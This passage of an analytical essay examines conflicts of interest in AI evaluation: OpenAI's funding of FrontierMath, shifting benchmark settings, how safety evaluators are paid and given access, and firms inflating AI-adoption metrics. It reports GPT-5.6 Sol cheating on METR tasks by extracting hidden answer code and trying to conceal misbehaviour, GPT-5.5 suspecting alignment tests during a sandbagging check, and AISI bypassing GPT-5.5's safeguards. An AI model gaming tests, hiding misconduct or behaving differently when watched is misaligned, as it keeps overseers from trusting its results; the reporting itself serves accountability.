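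Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a revised version of its paper, but didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Epoch explained both in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the web forum LessWrong.

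More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath. According to the contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, they signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email each other about the problems, to prevent leaks. Many did not know that an AI company would receive their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI lab was paying, and had never said which lab. The contract stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI, but not from telling every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

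Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Other users urged Epoch to get this in writing, though one contributor doubted that it would help, since outsiders couldn't check. Even under a ban on training, a developer could use the problems to choose between experimental versions of a model, as developers can on Arena, and gradually fit the model to the test without training it on the answers. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all.

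The held-back problems were supposed to make such assurances unnecessary. Besiroglu wrote as if they already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing them. So nobody outside OpenAI had verified its score when the company announced it. Glazer personally believed the score, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had reached 2%. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 had achieved this with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing on each answer. After OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking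 scandal*). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored about 10% on Epoch's own test.

There are several innocent explanations. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results included a second, lower score, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

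The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Even if the larger set contained all 180 and the December model had failed all 110 extra problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%.

The rest probably came from differences in the model and the amount of computing. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested both versions of o3. The December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with more. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released version was a different model and that customers couldn't use as much computing. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC puzzle dataset, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the released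 model did much worse on a test run by someone else, so there is no need to suppose that OpenAI cheated on FrontierMath.

That did little to help customers who remembered the 25%. There was a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported 32% with a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11%. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said he was fairly sure the public couldn't get the higher performance from the model. As with Llama 4 on Arena, the publicized score came from a different version than the one released.

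### Did having the answers help?

Epoch later compared models' scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their scores on the held-back problems. By then it had added Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard problems, to the original Tiers 1–3. The table shows OpenAI's access and the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model, as reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

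| | Private problems | OpenAI has the problem | OpenAI has the solution | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage. OpenAI also had the text of the 53 held-back problems and could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Tier 4 is a better test because OpenAI had never received 20 of its problems in any form, and GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them among the held-back 20.

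These results are reassuring about the 2026 models, but they can't show what happened with o3. OpenAI's access also hasn't kept it in first place. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch now discloses this, along with the funding, beside the scores.

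### What the secrecy hid

Keeping the problems secret stops developers from training on the answers, deliberately or by accident, but it also stops mathematicians from finding mistakes. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark with the help of AI and found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Every model's score rose, while the ranking stayed much the same. The errors had therefore made models look worse than they were for up to a year and a half, which was not in OpenAI's interest.

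Publication alone wouldn't have caught every error. One of the few public sample problems contained a formula that made no sense, and nobody told Epoch for four months. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* is by the mathematician who finally reported the error, having spotted it in five minutes.

Errors in an answer key can help expose models that have memorised it, because those models repeat the wrong answers, while a model that solves the problems properly answers differently and gets no credit. Anyone with the models' old answers could look for matches with the errors, which would be hard to explain innocently.

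Secrecy also makes a score hard to interpret. Although o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, the same mathematician found that it did worse on school competition problems requiring proofs than he had in ninth grade. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed less creativity than their subject matter suggested, because their answers had to be easy for a computer to check, but he couldn't look at the problems to find out. Glazer replied that he wasn't sure the privacy was worth the effort of explaining the results without showing the questions.

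Epoch has since started using problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Epoch provides them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. However, such problems can't distinguish between models that solve none of them. In the month that GPT-5.4 Pro set a record on FrontierMath, it solved none of the open problems in an earlier Epoch collection.

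### Firms that sell training data and rank the results

OpenAI bought a test from Epoch. Other evaluators sell training data to AI developers. Scale AI, for example, hires experts to write questions and sample answers for training, and it also ranks models on private tests. Its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it ranked.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 analysis of such firms, describes several ways this could distort a ranking. A firm might choose test questions that suit its best customers, either deliberately or because its test questions happen to resemble its training questions. If the same experts write training answers and judge the test, they will probably prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

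The analysis tests the last possibility in a simulation. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the experts at two rival data firms. Each answered 10,000 requests, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. The two new models then answered 805 other requests, and both simulated firms judged their answers.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
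|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

On a rating scale like Arena's, the model trained on Claude's answers would be 81 points ahead on one firm's leaderboard and 7 points behind on the other's. Neither firm cheated or gave its customer any test questions. AI judges are known to favour their own writing, and human experts may do so less, so the simulation shows how the bias could arise but doesn't measure its size at Scale or any other real firm.

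A developer can also buy a stake in an evaluator. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Even if Scale's rankings were fair, Meta's rivals would have good reason to hesitate before sending Scale an unreleased model.

A developer's money doesn't have to spoil a test, however. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to run its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish the results. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4, which was partly due to technical failures on 8 of the 48 problems. The terms mattered more here than the payment. Epoch had agreed to keep the name of FrontierMath's own sponsor secret.

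### One benchmark, many settings

Developers can also raise a score on a benchmark they neither paid for nor own, because they usually run the test themselves. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real faults in open-source software, each of which people had checked was fixable. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of them and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch also leaves out 16 because they don't run reliably on its computers, and developers have had similar problems.

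The effect is small, but it could reverse the ranking of two models that score within 3 points of each other. A model that fixes 75% of 477 faults has fixed 358. If it would have failed the other 23, its score on all 500 would be 71.6%.

Extra attempts can make more difference. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertised a score of 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports that this came from running several attempts in parallel and ranking them to pick one, and that the model scored 63.7% on the same 489 tasks without this. Counting the 11 missing tasks as failures would lower that to 62.3%. The higher score is real, since a customer who paid for the extra attempts and ranked them the same way could get the same benefit, but a customer who makes one attempt should expect the lower score.

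When a tester counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, somebody has to know the answer to pick the right attempt. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in each of two runs, and 17% if Epoch counted every problem it solved at least once. A customer with an unsolved problem would have two different answers and no answer key to help choose between them.

A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold used to test it. Princeton's results for *Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025)* include scores of 54% with one scaffold and 24% with another on a shorter version of SWE-bench Verified. For its own tests of that model, Anthropic added a planning tool that it didn't publish. *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* explains that the software company Augment Code, which adapted Anthropic's setup, had to work out the tool for itself.

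Anthropic then kept changing its settings. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 5 runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Some of these changes made the test stricter or the result more precise, so they don't look like an attempt to inflate scores. But differences between the scores partly reflect changes in the test, so they aren't a clean measure of how fast Claude improved.

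OpenAI changed benchmark scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours of publishing it on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's score on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Only 41 Tier 4 problems are still private, so these three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The first change, a difference of four problems, doubled Astra's lead from 10 points to 20.

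Astra's reported rate of false statements fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Other corrections favoured Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a medical benchmark. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had wanted to publish its best estimates.

The scaffold made a far larger difference to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from ARC Prize. ARC Prize measured 63% with its standard scaffold and 99.9% with a more powerful one. OpenAI announced 99.99%, with a general disclaimer that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort. Even 63% was well above the score of every other public model, so OpenAI could have claimed first place with the lower score.

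Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because developers are still adjusting the model and the test in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what they changed about a test whenever they revise a score.

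## Safety evaluators and the developers that admit them

FrontierMath measures an ability that developers like to advertise, while safety evaluations test for things they might rather not find, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or its willingness to deceive the people supervising it. System cards report both kinds of test.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or just over two per card. The same outside evaluators recur in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test. Most of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than chance would explain.

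The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A count of evaluations gives a quick test the same weight as months of work, and it omits tests that no system card mentions. Evaluators have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. At METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR (2026)).

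An evaluator could lose money by displeasing a funder, but that doesn't show that it changed a result. No published study appears to have measured whether funding affects what AI safety evaluators find. Comparing how often paid and unpaid evaluators report problems wouldn't be enough to measure this. Suppose evaluators paid by developers reported serious problems in 20% of their tests, and unpaid evaluators did so in 40%. The fees might have made the first group lenient, or developers might have hired that group for routine tests while the unpaid evaluators concentrated on the most capable models. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need both groups to test the same models with the same access.

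### Fees, donations and former colleagues

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and a few government evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units of text that developers charge for). It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She cited this openness and the free access as examples of METR's conflicting incentives.

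Donors can have stakes in developers too. METR received some of its money on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. AISI, itself an evaluator, also donates to METR.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market fee. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

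These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good result, but Apollo may still want the next contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluators have a reason to be lenient whenever developers can choose among them.

UK AISI is part of the British government, so it doesn't need developers' fees. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are.

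The terms for Irregular, a commercial security firm, are harder to establish. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It doesn't name those who accept, or say whether it paid for Irregular's assessment of GPT-5, which it lists among the work it reviewed before publication.

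Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. Barnes says METR needs people who might otherwise work for a developer, and must compete with developers' salaries to hire them. Financial regulators hire from banks for similar reasons. A rule like Apollo's covers shares in a developer, but an evaluator who hopes to work for that developer in two years may have more to lose than one who owns a few shares.

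### Early access as payment

Even METR, which takes no fees, relies on developers for early access. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can also test other companies' models after release, but that is too late to affect the developer's decision to release them.

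Suppose an evaluator values early access to a developer's next model at $2 million, counting the research it allows and the donations it attracts. If a blunt report would raise the chance of losing that access from 5% to 20%, its expected cost would be $300,000. If the evaluator would also lose a $500,000 fee along with the access, the expected cost would be $375,000. Refusing the fee would therefore remove only a fifth of the financial incentive to soften the report.

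These figures are invented, and they leave out the incentives for candor. METR's donors presumably want candid reports, and a developer that suddenly excluded METR would attract suspicion. A lesser-known evaluator has less protection against being excluded.

Free tokens are an awkward case because paying for them would make METR a customer of the companies it tests, and large tests would cost a lot. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat a foundation's grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but count a provider's credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the necessary computing, funding and model access had partial independence at most. That result partly follows from their definition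 of independence, which requires that an evaluator can continue its work without a provider's approval. Still, the distinction between grants and credits is useful, because a developer can't take back a foundation's grant after a bad report.

The amount of free use a developer gives an evaluator can also change the result, even if it doesn't influence anyone's judgement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with only enough credits for the smaller test would have reported that the model was less dangerous.

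Access to a model's reasoning can matter as much. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo also read the reasoning behind the answers, and in 52% of these samples it found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo would not have seen these signs in the answers alone, and they matter because the model might have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected a test.

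### Who approves the report

METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude gave the public very little protection. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR described the tests as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits.

Evaluators now publish much more, but OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors write. OpenAI has published excerpts from some of its contracts. One treats everything an assessor produces with an unreleased model as confidential, including the assessor's own results. Another does not treat results from the publicly available version as confidential, and its restrictions on most other information end after two years, though not those on trade secrets. Under terms like these, an evaluator gains most of its freedom to speak after the model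 is released, when a warning can no longer affect the release decision. If the developer keeps a model for internal use, the evaluator could wait much longer.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

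The November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice (METR). METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts to the earlier GPT-5 report were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that, but they do know that OpenAI had a veto.

### Which way the bias runs

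An advertising platform wants to report a high return, but it is less obvious what score a developer wants on a safety test. A low score for dangerous abilities may let the developer avoid a delay or expensive safeguards, while a high score shows customers and investors that the model is powerful.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could have supported either message. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

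| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

OpenAI would prefer the estimate of 11 hours if it wanted Sol to look safe, and the estimate of 270 if it wanted to impress investors. METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. Although its own test left open whether Sol could fully automate AI research, METR concluded that it couldn't, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

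Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that current incentives favour dramatic findings about what models *can* do over careful findings about what they are *likely* to do. A model that schemes in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in 50%. Developers also benefit, because evidence that a model could help a hacker is also evidence that it is good at programming. They can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in a system card.

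Evaluators have their own incentive to report frightening results, which make their work seem more necessary. Leicht notes that many of them share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. He also cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses with no role in the policy debate, and that others decide when developers must use them. That would end the conflict between evaluation and advocacy, but it would give evaluators more reason to please developers, because they would depend on repeat business.

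Leicht argues from incentives and does not measure how often they change a result. Whether a developer wants a high or low score probably depends on what the score triggers. If a developer has promised costly safeguards for any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability, it has a strong reason to prefer 49. Without such a promise, a score of 80 would be good publicity. The same developer could want low scores on one test and high scores on another.

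A low rate of bad behaviour can be hard to interpret. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. If a later model showed far less such behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide it.

### The burden of proof

Some campaigners think developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Under the present system, a developer may go ahead unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Donors and taxpayers pay for much of the testing, and the developer decides what the testers can see. If the testers find no danger, the public may take that as approval, although AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive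 and don't designate any system as safe.

Leicht also worries that when an evaluator reports something alarming and the developer releases the model anyway, people get used to ignoring evaluations. If the model causes no visible harm, sceptics can say the evaluators were wrong, even if the warning was only meant to be about later models. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, though the recommendation needn't come from the evaluator.

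The reply to the campaigners is that evaluators didn't put the burden on the public. In most countries, a company can sell a new product until a law restricts it, and someone has to persuade legislators to pass that law. American drug companies must now prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but establishing that requirement took decades of legislation, and regulators needed people who knew how to test drugs. AI evaluators could provide the equivalent skills. Illinois has already passed a law requiring large developers to hire outside auditors every year.

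The campaigners also say evaluation has drawn money and skilled people away from efforts to pass stricter laws. That is possible, but nobody knows what those people would have achieved otherwise. The campaigners' objection is strongest when a developer cites a voluntary test as a reason not to make testing compulsory.

### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, sets out their position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside assessors can check a developer's own tests, try different methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The forum says this work complements internal testing rather than replacing it. It also says that developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and should give them only the information they need.

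There are practical reasons for this. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside organisations have the necessary skills, and an assessor with poor security could leak a dangerous model or a trade secret. Repeating every test would also be expensive. But the seller itself weighs these reasons against the value of an outside check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework only 25% for outside replication of its tests, because the company makes no firm commitment to it. The forum also acknowledges that the field still lacks a sustainable way to pay assessors.

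OpenAI says it offers to pay outside assessors because the field needs stable funding. It cites its gpt-oss models as a case where outside advice made a difference. Before releasing the models for anyone to download, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method instead. It changed the process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. The example shows that assessors can improve a test, but not that they can delay a release.

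The 2026 playbook is mostly about making results easier to interpret. OpenAI wants evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which tools and budget the model had, and how they checked for cheating. The playbook cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks.

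OpenAI also tells evaluators to use the strongest realistic setup when measuring what a model can do, and asks them to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent. This should make dangerous abilities easier to see, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply wants low danger scores. It also shows OpenAI's products at their best. Whatever the motive, the advice is technically sound, because a serious attacker would use the best tools available.

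### Bad news from admitted evaluators

Evaluators with privileged access have published criticism of the developers that granted it. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low, and it gave METR non-public material to review. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later updated its review but left the original online, with an appendix on the differences.

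AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI provided for testing. Its experts used OpenAI's Codex to build the software for the attack. OpenAI described the result in its playbook, along with Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested. Apollo's evaluation is the most relevant to the question of fees because Apollo normally charges for its work, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it paid for this one.

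These examples show that developers don't admit only evaluators who will praise them. We can't tell from them how often evaluators softened or dropped findings, because the resulting reports look just like honest favourable ones. As far as the published accounts show, none of these findings stopped a release. A developer can easily tolerate criticism that does it little harm, but it might be less tolerant if an evaluator's report could keep a model off the market.

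## Companies measuring their own AI adoption

When a company buys AI tools for its staff, the people who chose the tools often judge the results too. The manager of the AI programme wants to keep her budget, and an executive who announced a target for AI use wants to report that the company met it. Consultants can expect more work from a client whose programme looks promising than from one that cancels its programme. The company's owners pay for the tools even if they don't help.

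Companies can easily find flattering figures on their own AI adoption. Many count how many employees use AI each week or how many tokens they consume, but these figures measure use rather than results. The share of code written by AI has the same flaw as attribution in advertising, because it credits AI with code that employees might have written anyway. Hours saved would be closer to an incremental effect, but companies usually ask users how long the work would have taken without AI, and users have to guess.

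### Usage targets at Amazon and Meta

Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and in early 2026 it began tracking their token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*. One leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI programming platform. Some employees raised their rank by giving AI agents pointless tasks. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* quotes one who did so after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but that several employees worried that managers were watching anyway.

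Amazon closed Kirorank in May. The company said the ranking had achieved its purpose, but Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had created extra costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The inflation is well documented, and it came from ordinary employees. The accounts don't show that anyone in management knowingly presented the padded counts as a productivity gain.

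Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, and the rising value of its stake in Anthropic recently supplied nearly half of its profits. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". A Meta employee had built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is an average of 700 million tokens each, or roughly 500 million words of AI input and output. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

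Some companies soon changed their minds because of the bills. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At her example of $200 a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers would spend $48 million a year. According to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI by June. Padded token counts raise a company's bill, which can alert it to the problem, but employees' overestimates of the hours they save do not.

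Amazon still uses token counts and lines of code to measure AI adoption, although its engineering leaders called these measures "deeply flawed" in a memo published in October 2026. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that they also told engineers that if AI didn't help with their work, this was "a finding, not a failing". Tilo (2026) explains in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the leaders nevertheless defended careful use of the measures, arguing that the teams that had embraced AI most were also delivering more.

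This correlation is weak evidence. Good teams may adopt new tools sooner, and a team with more work will use more of every tool, so AI use and delivery could rise together even if AI contributed little. eBay's regressions failed for much the same reason. The memo sensibly tells managers to check whether the heaviest users deliver more, but comparing them with lighter users has the same problem. Amazon now also tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. That count is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but it doesn't show what the engineers would have done without AI.

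### What sixteen developers believed

METR tested users' estimates directly in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks that they chose themselves, each taking about two hours.

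The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all tasks, the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, developers using AI could not look more productive by splitting one job into several.

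The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

If a company had surveyed these developers after 1,000 two-hour tasks, the manager of its AI programme could have reported in good faith that the company had saved 400 hours, when it had actually lost 380.

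The task times also came from the developers' own records, which showed a slowdown even though their overall impression was of a speed-up. Biased records are unlikely to explain the slowdown, since people who believe AI is helping would be more likely to understate the time they spend with it. A company could therefore learn something by asking staff to log their hours rather than give a general impression, but it would still need a control group.

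Becker and colleagues warned that many likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting and that later models might well speed up the same developers. Models have since improved greatly, and even METR's lowest estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, was 11 hours. The 19% slowdown is now of historical interest, but the trial's evidence that experienced users can misjudge their own time savings by about 40 percentage points is still relevant.

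### Why METR could not repeat the test

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals included zero (METR, 2026).

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

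This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI reduces the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the experiment, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but doesn't know by how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect and estimated the speed-up at 20%. It had to extrapolate from work that developers were willing to submit, so it can't rule out much larger speed-ups on work they didn't submit.

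The original trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down in early 2025, but found it "much much harder to believe" a few months later.

Developers also began running several AI agents at once and doing other things while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. They might count the waiting time as work and underestimate the time saved, or ignore the time spent checking the agents' results and overestimate it.

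### Reported gains and measured ones

By spring 2026, technical workers were reporting large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, and the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question.

The two measures can differ even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project and does what would have taken 45 hours without AI. In the other 10 hours, she builds an interactive chart that would have taken 75 hours without AI. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so AI has tripled her speed. But if the chart is worth only five hours of progress on the project, the value of her week's work has risen by 25%, from 40 hours of progress to 50. A report of hours saved would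 count all 75 hours for the chart, even though she would never have built it by hand.

METR doubts some of the larger answers. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them better calibrated, or too pessimistic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

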